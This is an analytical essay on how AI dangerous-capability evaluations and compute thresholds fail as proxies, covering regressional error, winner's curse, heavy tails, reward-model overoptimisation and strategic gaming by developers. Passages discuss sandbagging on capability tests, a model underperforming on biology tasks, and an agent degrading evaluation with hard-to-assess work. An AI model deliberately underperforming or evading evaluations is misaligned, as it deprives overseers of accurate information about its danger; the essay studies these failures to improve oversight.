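# Regressional and adversarial Goodhart failure in AI evaluation and compute thresholds

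## What AI thresholds measure and how a proxy can fail

Many rules for artificial intelligence apply once a number passes a threshold. A developer may promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain score on a test of dangerous knowledge, and a law may place duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a certain amount of computation. Both rules are meant to address the harm a model could do, but nobody can observe that directly, so they use the number as a proxy. Goodhart's law is the tendency of such proxies to become less reliable once people act on them. The name covers several mechanisms, two of which matter most for AI rules. In regressional failure, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. In adversarial failure, a party whose aims differ from the rule-maker's responds to the measure.

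In November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 with a system card, a document reporting its tests of the model. In one test, PhD-level experts wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Some had the model's help, while a control group had only the internet. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat the result as an important signal if the model's help more than doubled the average score, or if the assisted protocols averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. The assisted group averaged 1.97 times the control group's score, with 5.8 critical failures. Neither result crossed its threshold, but the score ratio was only 1.5 per cent below the limit.

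We can conclude very little from the ratio of 1.97 alone. The assisted group averaged 0.668, which puts the control group, who didn't use the model, at about 0.339. If the control group had averaged 0.334, about 0.005 lower, the ratio would have been exactly at the threshold of 2. Both groups also had four days, twice as long as in the trial of the older Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic reports that the extra time raised the control group's average. We don't know what the ratio would have been over two days.

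A score of 2.03 would not have shown that the model was dangerous either. Anthropic described its lines as highly conservative, because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol and because skill at writing protocols may correlate poorly with success in a laboratory. The trial was meant to help determine whether the model could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic judged that it could not, but found this conclusion less clear than it would have liked, partly because it has a limited understanding of who the threatening actors are and how a capability would translate into risk. A score just under the line therefore indicates that the model probably lacks the capability only if the line sits well below the point of danger, the testers drew out the best the model can do, and the error in the score is small.

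### Goals, proxies and lines

The *goal*, G, is the property the rule-maker cares about. In the virus trial, it is the real help a model could give a weapons programme. The *proxy*, M, is the number measured in its place, which in the trial is the ratio of 1.97. A *threshold* is a value of M at which a rule, restriction or further check begins to apply. A *pass line* is the score below which a developer treats a model as lacking a dangerous capability. Developers may set it below the level at which they think danger begins, and the gap between the two is the *safety margin*.

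Anthropic calls its pass lines "rule-out" thresholds, meaning that they can rule out a capability but not confirm it. Its suite of small AI research tasks had a pass line of 0.6. If a model scored below that, Anthropic would feel confident that it could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model scored above it, the company would look more closely. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, so Anthropic relied instead on a survey of 18 of its own technical staff. None of them believed the model could do that job, and Anthropic concluded that it still fell short.

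Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* similarly provides for an "alert threshold", which flags that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro met the alert threshold for cybersecurity by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of tasks. It solved none of 13 in a newer set from start to finish. The company judged that the model had not reached the dangerous level. When it cannot rule out that a model has reached that level, its policy is to say so and add safeguards accordingly.

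There are two kinds of AI thresholds. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve companies' policies and lists such thresholds first among their shared elements. One example is Anthropic's CB-2, which a model crosses if it can stand in for the scarce human experts now needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. A *compute threshold* applies to the amount of computation used to train a model, or to the performance of chips. Training computation is measured as the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP. This total is fairly easy to count but only loosely tied to harm, while capability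 tests measure something closer to the harm but with more error.

Even a capability test can be a poor proxy for what it is meant to measure. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, Anthropic announced that it would drop a test in which models design DNA fragments because it increasingly doubted that a good score meant the designs would work biologically. The automatic grader could reject valid approaches and accept useless ones. For the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic relied largely on human experts, who rated the model's help from 0 to 4. Their ratings are also a proxy, and a noisy one. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment, agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2,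 but noted that the expert exercises may have involved fewer than ten people and that no third party had checked the finding.

### Ceilings and floors

Most of these thresholds, including those for dangerous capabilities and training compute, are ceilings. The developer wants to stay below them because safeguards or legal duties apply above them. A safety benchmark, such as a measure of how often a model refuses harmful requests, sets a floor that the developer wants to exceed.

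Which scoring errors are dangerous depends on whether the threshold is a ceiling or a floor. Under a ceiling, the dangerous error is a score that is too low, which can happen if testers give the model too little time or computing effort, or if the model refuses questions it could have answered. The outside review raised this concern about one of the CB-2 tests, estimating that human participants had two to ten times the resources that Anthropic allowed the model. A score that is too high is the danger under a floor, and contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can cause it. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5, while working through a competition mathematics problem, reached the wrong sum but then wrote down the correct answer, which suggests memorisation. Contamination would make a model look safer than it is on a safety benchmark, but would more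 likely produce a false alarm on a test of dangerous knowledge.

Selective reporting can also be cautious or misleading, depending on the test. For its automated biology tests, Anthropic used the highest score from any snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 (a snapshot is a copy of the model saved during training). That is the cautious choice when a score has to stay below a ceiling. A developer that did the same with a safety benchmark would be reporting its best result and hiding the rest.

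One benchmark can serve in both roles. Anthropic advertised Claude Opus 4.5's score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, where a higher score attracts customers. It also used the 45 hardest tasks from that set to check for dangerous autonomy, with a threshold of 50%. The model solved 21 of them, two short of a majority. A company in that position has a commercial reason to raise its overall score and a regulatory reason to keep its score on the hardest tasks down. The commercial reason has probably been stronger in practice, which gives some protection against deliberate underperformance on general skills but almost none on narrow ones such as virology, where few customers would miss the ability.

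### Goodhart's law and optimisation

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related point about social statistics, in versions dating back to 1969. He held that the more people use an indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. The popular slogan, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who used it in a 1997 paper on audits of British universities. Campbell had corruption in mind, but Goodhart did not specify who or what breaks the regularity, and the slogan gives no mechanism.

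In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) tried to supply the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, building on an earlier list by Garrabrant. They concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed, since neither man formalised his idea. They define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal (G) and its proxy (M) to collapse. In their basic model, a "regulator" cannot see G, so it sets a threshold c and permits only cases where M is at least c. If the threshold is a ceiling instead of a floor, the regulator permits only cases where M is at most c.

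"Optimisation" here means anything that makes some values of M more likely than others to be selected, and much of it looks ordinary. A rule-maker optimises by admitting only the models on one side of a threshold. A developer can optimise by choosing among snapshots, training a model further with the test in mind, or arranging a training run so that its total FLOP stays under a limit. It can also repeat a test and decide afterwards which result counts. On one of Anthropic's research tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's best attempt scored 0.975, above the threshold of 0.9, but its average was below 0.9, so whether the model crossed the threshold depended on which of the two counted.

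A model can also lower its own score by recognising a test and deliberately performing worse than it could, which is called sandbagging. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no instance of this. It did find that a version without safety training, used to keep refusals from spoiling the tests, still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. A model's habits can therefore lower its score without any intent to do so, though Anthropic considered the effect too small to change its conclusions.

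### Four kinds of failure

Regressional failure can occur without bad intentions or any change in the world. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the measure M equals the goal G plus random noise. Cases with a high M tend to have both a high G and a large error in their favour, so their true value is on average lower than their score. Under a ceiling, where low scores are selected, the true value tends to be higher than the score. If a developer tests twenty snapshots for dangerous skills and releases the one with the lowest score, it has probably picked a weak model that also scored too low by chance, so the released model is probably more capable than its score indicates. Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional failure the most fundamental of the four kinds because any inexact measure produces it.

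Extremal failure begins when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. The relation may have been a simplification that worked in ordinary cases, or the underlying process may change beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. In AI, scores on hour-long programming tasks may track research ability well among weak models but stop doing so once models solve nearly all such tasks and still cannot carry a project through several weeks. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.5 as being in roughly this position.

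In causal failure, someone intervenes on the proxy but the goal does not change, because the proxy does not cause it. For example, a teacher who changes students' grades does not change what they have learned. Likewise, training a model to refuse questions about viruses lowers its virology score, but anyone who gets past the refusals can still use its knowledge. Developers therefore test versions without the refusals. Manheim and Garrabrant call the failure causal when the regulator's own action produces it, through a mistaken view of cause and effect or a lack of foresight. Merely choosing among existing models by their scores does not produce it.

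Adversarial failure requires a second party whose goals differ from the regulator's. That party may already have those goals and exploit its knowledge of how the regulator will select, or the regulator may create the motive by attaching a reward to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant name the second case after the story, possibly a legend, that colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. In their formula, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric. If the threshold is a ceiling, the metric is subtracted instead. For example, a developer that faces expensive safeguards above a certain virology score benefits from a lower score, whether or not the model is any less dangerous, and might therefore give the model poor tools for the test.

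These kinds of failure often occur together. In the adversarial kind, the second party always works by causing or worsening one of the other three. For example, a developer that reruns a noisy test until the score falls below the pass line exploits the test's existing random error without changing the model or the questions.

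## Regressional failure: selecting on measurement error

Every test of an AI model has some error. This year's questions may happen to be ones the model answers correctly, or a grader may be unusually strict. If we know how large such errors typically are, we can calculate how far to trust a score near a threshold.

### The shrinkage formula

Suppose true capability, G, is normally distributed across a population of models, with mean μ. A model's score is M = G + E, where the error E is also normal, has mean zero and is independent of G. The rule-maker knows a model's score, m, and wants the best estimate of its true capability.

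If m is well above μ, m is too high an estimate, because middling models outnumber excellent ones and some of them score high by luck.

To find out by how much, we can split capability into a part that moves with the score and a remainder. For some fraction r, let the remainder be U = (G − μ) − r(M − μ). Since G and E are independent, the covariance of G with M is simply Var(G), and the covariance of U with M is Var(G) − r[Var(G) + Var(E)]. This equals zero when

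r = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)).

For variables that are jointly normal, zero covariance means independence. With this value of r, the score therefore carries no information about U, which averages zero whatever the model scored. The expected capability of a model that scored m is then

E[G | M = m] = μ + r(m − μ).

The fraction r is the test's *reliability*, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between models. If r is 1, the score is exact. If r is 0.5, we should expect half of a model's lead over the average to be luck. Some uncertainty remains after this correction because U still varies from model to model, with variance (1 − r)Var(G).

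### A running example

Suppose true capability, G, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models, and models are dangerous from G = 2 upward, which about 2.3% of them exceed. If the test's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the test's reliability is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8.

Suppose a model scores 1.8, which is below the danger level of 2. Its expected capability is lower still, at 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44, but the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.447. The danger level is only 1.25 standard deviations above 1.44, so the model has about a 10% chance of being dangerous. At a score of exactly 2, the chance would be about 19%.

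A rule-maker who will accept a 5% chance at most has to put the pass line lower. On a normal curve, 5% of cases lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the pass line c has to satisfy

0.8c + 1.645 × 0.447 = 2,

which gives c ≈ 1.58. The safety margin is the remaining 0.42.

The 5% applies to a model that scores exactly 1.58. Most models score far lower, and only about 0.2% of all models under that line are dangerous. But about 9% of dangerous models would score under 1.58 and pass, and about 27% would pass if the line were at 2. The right margin depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

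All of these figures also depend on the population of models being tested. The formula pulls a score towards that population's average, which may be higher for a new generation of models. If the mean were 1 instead of 0, with the same spread, a model scoring 1.58 would have an expected capability of 1.46 and about a 12% chance of being dangerous. The pass line would have to drop to about 1.33, even though the test and the danger level had not changed.

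The choice of population also determines whether a score is likely to overstate or understate capability. On average, scores above the population mean overstate it and scores below the mean understate it. If the mean is 0, a model that scores just under a ceiling of 2 is probably less capable than its score suggests. A low score picked from a group of models that are all quite capable, or from several tests of the same model, tends to understate capability.

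### The winner's curse

When contractors bid for a job, each estimates what it will cost, and the lowest bid wins. The winner has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money, even if the contractors' estimates are right on average. This effect is called the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect in decision analysis, where someone estimates the value of several options and chooses the one that looks best. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the error is in the estimate of how good the chosen option will be, and that the choice itself need not be bad.

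In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options have equal value, and each has an estimate that is right on average, with an error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average. This overstatement shrinks, though slowly, as the true values move apart, because the best option is then more likely to win on merit. With true values one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. With values two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. These numbers come from *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). Because of a simulation mistake, the original paper had put the last two overstatements at 0.22 and 0.05.

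The effect grows with the number of estimates. Under a ceiling, the lowest score is the favourable one, so the curse makes a model look weaker than it is. The table below shows this for a model from the running example whose true capability is exactly 2. Its developer runs the test several times, with a fresh error each time, and reports the lowest score.

| Number of tests | Average lowest score | Chance that the lowest score is under 1.58 |
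|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 20% |
| 3 | 1.58 | 49% |
| 10 | 1.23 | 89% |
| 30 | 0.98 | 99.9% |

On average, three tests are enough to use up the whole safety margin. After that, each further test lowers the reported score less, because the expected extreme of n normal errors grows only about as fast as √(2 log n). Going from 1 test to 10 lowers the average reported score by 0.77, while going from 10 to 30 lowers it by another 0.25. These numbers are the same whether the developer meant to deceive anyone or simply thought the lowest run was the cleanest. The same arithmetic applies when a company picks scores from many variants of a model, as long as the variants are about equally capable.

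If the models differ in true capability, selecting on score picks up real differences as well as measurement errors. If 10 models are drawn at random from the running example's population, the highest scorer will have an average score of 1.72 and an average true capability of 1.38. With 100 models, the averages are 2.80 and 2.24. In this example, selecting harder widens the average gap between score and capability from 0.34 to 0.56, but it still yields a much more capable model.

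By the shrinkage formula, multiplying each of those scores by 0.8 removes the gap on average. Smith and Winkler use a method of this kind, and so does Gelman. The analyst estimates how much the options really differ, then shrinks each estimate accordingly before comparing them. For repeated tests of a single model, all the variation between scores is error, so the right estimate starts from the average of all the runs. Someone who has only the lowest score cannot make this correction without knowing how many runs there were.

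### When large errors are common

So far we have assumed that errors are normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare. An error of four standard deviations or more in a given direction occurs about once in 30,000 tests. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Under a power law, for example, doubling the size of an error divides its probability by the same factor however large the error already is.

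With normal error, a higher score always means a higher expected goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that heavier tails can break this rule when the measure equals the goal plus an independent error. They consider keeping only the cases above some threshold on the measure, then raising the threshold. If the goal and the error are both normal, the correlation between goal and measure among the remaining cases falls towards zero, but extremely slowly, and the expected goal keeps rising.

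El-Mhamdi and Hoang then consider a goal that can only lie between 0 and 1. If the error is exponential, the expected goal rises at first and then levels off. An exponential error has no memory, which means that among errors above a given value, the average excess is the same whatever that value is. Once the threshold is so high that every remaining case needs a sizeable error to pass, raising it further selects for larger errors and leaves the expected goal unchanged. They call this a weak Goodhart's law because further selection is useless but not harmful.

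With a power-law error, further selection does harm, and they call this the strong form. A case with goal g needs an error of at least m − g to get over a threshold of m. Under a power law, the average excess is proportional to the size of the error needed, so the cases that need the largest errors also overshoot the threshold by the most. If the probability density of the error falls as its size to the power −β, the average measure among the passing cases with goal g is

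m + (m − g)/(β − 2).

This gets smaller as g gets larger, so among the cases that pass, the worst ones have the best scores. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations, the error's standard deviation is only 1/256 of the goal's, yet as the threshold goes up, the expected goal first rises, then falls sharply, and eventually returns to the average of all the cases, the value it would have without selection.

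A high correlation between goal and measure gives limited protection when errors follow a power law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can then be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of cases than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation over all cases. With ρ = 0.99, the minimum is the top 14%. In the running example, ρ is about 0.89 and the formula gives one half, though this is only a rough guide because they derived the rule for smaller errors. If the error is normal, stricter selection is harmless at the same correlation.

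Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, again for independent errors, that if the error's tail is heavy enough and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, raising the threshold on the measure eventually brings the expected goal back to its overall average. Intuitively, a very large sum involving heavy-tailed quantities is usually due to one extreme value, so if the error is more likely than the goal to be extreme, a very high score is mostly evidence of a very large error. If instead the error's tail falls faster than any exponential curve and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal grows without limit as the threshold rises.

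Test scores usually run from 0 to 100%, so their errors can't be strictly heavy-tailed, which would require errors of unlimited size. But a small chance of a large error can have much the same effect. Under a ceiling, it can make an extremely low score worse evidence of safety than a moderately low one. Suppose that in the running example one test in a hundred breaks down, perhaps because the model's tools fail to load, and then gives a score of around −4 (with a spread of 0.5) regardless of the model's capability. A model that scores −2 almost certainly had a working test. Its expected capability is −1.6, and it has almost no chance of being dangerous. If a model scores −4, there is about a 93% chance that the test broke down, so its expected capability is about −0.2 and it has about a 2% chance of being dangerous.

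### When the error depends on the goal

The error in a capability test may well depend on the capability. Abler models might refuse more of the dangerous questions, for example, so that the test underestimates them by more. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. If the goal and the error are jointly normal with covariance c, and the goal has the larger variance, they show that the expected goal among cases scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

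m × (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(E) + 2c).

When c = 0, the fraction is again the reliability. In the running example, if c is 0.25, so that abler models tend to have errors in their favour, the fraction falls from 0.8 to about 0.71. If c is −0.25, so that abler models tend to score too low, the fraction is 1 and a high score needs no shrinking. At −0.4 it is about 1.33, so high scorers are more capable than their scores indicate, and a rule-maker who still multiplied by 0.8 would correct in the wrong direction.

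When the goal and the error are normally distributed, dependence between them changes the size of the correction, but a higher threshold still selects a higher goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign because the goal keeps rising even as its correlation with the measure weakens among the selected cases. With heavy tails, dependence can make the failure much worse. In their example, the goal is never negative, and large errors are most likely when it is close to zero. Raising the threshold therefore drives the expected goal towards zero, its lowest possible value, whereas under independence it would only return to the average. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. They built this artificial example to show that such a failure is possible, but it does mean that a rule-maker can't judge how bad the failure will be from heavy tails alone.

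### Experiments with reward models

Testing these results requires knowing the goal as well as the proxy, and selecting very hard on the proxy. Experimenters can rarely do either with capability tests, but they can do both with reward models. A reward model is trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use its score as a proxy for what people want when they train chatbots.

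To see how reward model scores are distributed, Kwa and colleagues gave some public reward models 30,000 random strings of text, and gave one of them a further 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal. One was ambiguous, but it came from random strings, which are less realistic than a chatbot's answers. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. The theorems about thresholds also require the errors to be independent of the goal, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably not true in practice.

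The best-known experiment on selection is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), for which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the "gold" model and treated its score as the goal. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the results to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

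They then optimised a chatbot's answers against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers to a question and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot so that its answers get higher proxy scores. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a small proxy was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on a single question are erratic, and at 30,000 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55. The rise and fall in gold score is clear only in averages over many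 questions.

Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the average gold score R for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures the amount of optimisation and is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. The coefficient α is the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly that rate falls as d grows, so the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger proxies had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data on up to 1,000 answers, then found that it still fitted well at 60,000, which is better evidence than a fit to data they had already seen.

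They also compared their results with Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of failure. For regressional failure, they derive the shrinkage formula given above and show that it holds approximately when the error isn't normal, provided the error is small and bounded and the goal is normal. Under that formula, the expected gold score rises linearly with the proxy score. If regressional failure were the only kind present, selecting harder might raise the expected gold score by less than the proxy score, but it could never lower it. Since the gold score did fall, either the errors had a different distribution from the one assumed or another kind of failure occurred.

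Gao and colleagues mostly blame extremal failure. Hard selection finds answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, and the proxy's score stops tracking quality on those answers. For example, a proxy that has learned from ordinary answers that longer is better may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. They attribute the β term mainly to extremal failure, and the gap between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold curves to regressional failure. They didn't expect adversarial failure, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that were.

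This reading is plausible, but Gao and colleagues didn't test it separately. Heavy-tailed errors could also produce a rise and fall, and the experiment can't rule them out. Kwa and colleagues later found roughly normal scores, which counts somewhat against that explanation, though they examined different reward models. If Gao and colleagues are right, retraining the proxy on fresh judgements k times during reinforcement learning would, by their calculation, add βd log k to the final gold score but do nothing about the part of the failure they attribute to regression. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from one round to the next.

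Gao and colleagues could not neatly describe how the results depend on the amount of data used to train the proxy. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias studied this question with newer and larger models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new questions with 8,192 answers to each. For every proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score achieved with any amount of selection.

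They propose that the achievable gain grows in proportion to √min(log D, K), where D is the number of comparisons and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the developer allows. The reasoning resembles that behind the winner's curse. In their model, the answers' true values are independent draws from a normal distribution. D comparisons can give information about at most 2D answers, and the best of 2D draws exceeds the average by only about √(2 log 2D) standard deviations. More searching cannot extract information from the proxy that the comparisons did not supply, and allowing K to grow faster than log D risks over-optimisation. By this law, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit by only about 40%.

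For the smallest proxies, a curve in √(log D) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log D, 80.3% for one in √D and 57.1% for a straight line. The results were similar for the larger proxies, where √(log D) fit significantly better than log D when the comparisons were free of noise. Adding noise that reversed about a third of the comparisons lowered the fit to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and log D then fit the smallest proxies very slightly better than √(log D). These results are strong evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact square root, especially since each curve for the smallest proxies fits two constants to only ten points.

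Aouad and colleagues' law also doesn't explain the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiment. It describes the height of the peak, which the researchers found by checking each proxy's choices against the gold model. A rule-maker has no gold model, so they can't tell from the proxy score alone whether the peak has passed.

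## Adversarial failure: when the measured party responds to the threshold

Random error occurs regardless of where the pass line is. A developer, however, may know exactly where the line is and lose money if its model lands on the wrong side, so it has a reason to change the score. It can often do so without lying. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses "gaming" for methods that break no rules but bring an unintended advantage. Its example is the number of books in a child's home, which correlates strongly with success at school. If a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could fill their attics with unread books, and the number would then be a much weaker predictor of how well the children would do.

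### Who moves first and who knows what

In each adversarial case that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, the regulator first chooses a metric, and an agent who knows the metric then responds. The cases differ in where the agent's motive comes from and what the agent changes.

In the case named after Campbell's law, the regulator offers no reward, but the agent already has its own goal, G_A, which the regulator doesn't know about or underestimates. The regulator's metric equals its own goal plus an error, M_R = G_R + X. After seeing this metric, the agent selects which cases reach the regulator, without changing the cases themselves, by using its own metric, M_A = G_A × X. M_A is high when G_A and X are both strongly positive or both strongly negative. The regulator then keeps only cases with a high M_R, which removes most of those with a negative X, so the remaining cases tend to have a high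 G_A. If X averages zero and is independent of G_A, M_A is uncorrelated with G_A across all cases and becomes correlated with it only among those the regulator keeps. The agent therefore relies on the regulator's selection to advance its goal.

Under a ceiling, negative errors help the agent because they lower its score. A company with many versions of a model could submit only the profitable ones whose danger the test happens to underrate. A regulator that approves low scores would then approve these models, even though they are more dangerous than they look.

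In the normal cobra effect, the regulator creates the motive by attaching a reward or penalty to the metric. The agent then changes some other cause of the metric, one that the regulator never observed or that had always been constant. For example, if testers have always given models good software tools, a developer can lower the score by supplying poor ones, because nobody thought of tool quality as an influence on the score. This changes the causal structure, since differences in tools now produce differences in scores.

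In the non-causal cobra effect, the regulator also creates the motive, but the agent selects among the models and tests without changing them, for example by reporting only the most favourable of several test runs. This selection worsens regressional failure and can cause extremal failure if it is strong enough.

A measured party can also act before the regulator does. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models firms that spend effort on influencing how much weight a benchmark gives to each task, so the measure changes along with the scores. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures, but does not prove, that a capable AI agent could degrade an evaluation by producing work that the evaluator finds hard to assess.

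### When gaming is worth the cost

Suppose a model would score x on a test, which is above a ceiling of c. Getting under the ceiling is worth B to the developer, perhaps because it saves the expense of stronger safeguards. Lowering the score by an amount s costs k(s), which is zero when s is zero and rises with s. The developer gains nothing by stopping short of the ceiling and nothing by going further than it has to. If it moves the score at all, it therefore moves it by exactly x − c, and it does so only when

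k(x − c) < B.

The largest shift a developer will make, s*, is the one whose cost equals B. If the cost is proportional to the shift, so that k(s) = κs, then s* = B/κ. If the cost is κs²/2, then s* = √(2B/κ), and quadrupling B only doubles s*. The constant κ depends on how hard the test is to manipulate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) measures this difficulty for leaderboards by counting how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to train on to rank first.

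Developers whose models would score under the ceiling c anyway do nothing. Those whose models would score above c + s* also do nothing, because they are too far from the ceiling. All those in between lower their scores to c. The scores therefore show *bunching*, an excess of cases just on the favourable side of the threshold, with an empty stretch just above it. If the reward instead changed a little with every point, every developer would have some reason to shift its score, and the scores would not bunch.

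In the running example, the pass line is 1.58. If developers can lower a score by 0.5, models that would have scored up to 2.08 now pass. These additional models are about 4.7% of all models, and letting them through raises the share of dangerous models that pass from about 9% to about 32%.

If a developer lowers its model's score by the full 0.5, from 2.08 to 1.58, the model's expected capability is 0.8 × 2.08, or 1.66. That is 0.75 standard deviations below the danger level of 2, so the model has about a 23% chance of being dangerous. A rule-maker who takes the reported 1.58 at face value will put the chance at 5%. Most models moved to the threshold needed a smaller reduction, and the average chance of danger across all of them is about 11%.

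Real scores bunch at some cutoffs but not others. New York high school exam scores used to bunch just above the cutoffs because teachers deliberately raised some students' marks. The bunching disappeared after reforms in 2012 largely removed the opportunity to do this. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, contrast this with American credit scores from 2003, which showed no bunching at 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. Yelp restaurant ratings also showed no significant bunching at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star, although restaurants can plant fake reviews. Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that perfect bunching requires perfect information about the rule and perfect control over the score. They propose a model in which each party aims at a slightly wrong threshold, so the scores are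 less tightly bunched.

An AI developer that decides after a test which answers to count has about as much control over the score as the New York teachers had. A developer that weakens a model before the test does not know exactly what the score will be, so it would have to aim some distance below the line to be reasonably sure of passing. Its gaming might therefore not produce a visible cluster of scores near the line.

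Retesting also leaves little trace and requires no change to the model. A model whose true capability is exactly 2 has, as before, about a 20% chance of scoring under 1.58 on one test. If its developer may run five tests and report only the lowest score, the chance of passing is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The noise is the same as in regressional failure, but the failure becomes adversarial when the developer keeps testing in order to pass.

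As before, another test is worth running if the chance of passing it, multiplied by B, exceeds its cost. Retesting the model with a capability of 2 is therefore worthwhile as long as a test costs less than a fifth of the benefit. For a model with a capability of 3, five tests raise the chance of passing only from 0.2% to about 1%, so retesting also helps mainly models near the line. But the scores that retesting produces are spread out. If the developer of the model with a capability of 2 stops at the first score under 1.58, its reported score will average about 1.30, which looks comfortably safe.

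### Rules that anticipate gaming

In Hardt and colleagues' model, a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a player called Contestant may then alter their data at a cost. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy before the other responds. In the simplest version, both players know the population, the true classification and the costs. Jury wants to classify people correctly according to their original data, so it should judge a rule by how well it will work after Contestant has responded, even if another rule fits the original data better.

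*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which people with a score of at least 50 are qualified. If everyone can raise their score by up to 2 points, a cutoff of 52 classifies everybody correctly, because only qualified people can reach it. But qualified people with scores between 50 and 52 have to make an extra effort to get the result they already deserved.

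In the running example, a rule-maker who knows that every developer can lower its score by 0.5 could set the pass line at 1.08. If developers game when they need to, the models that pass will be exactly those with honest scores under 1.58. But about 9% of all models have honest scores between 1.08 and 1.58, and any of these will fail if its developer refuses to game. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that, within a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, assuming perfect responses leads to the rule that places the heaviest burden on qualified parties.

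Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it classified them more accurately than a standard method even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong. That is encouraging, but a spammer's costs are fairly easy to guess because, for example, removing a link to malware defeats the purpose of the message. A regulator would find it harder to guess what it costs an AI company to make a model look weaker.

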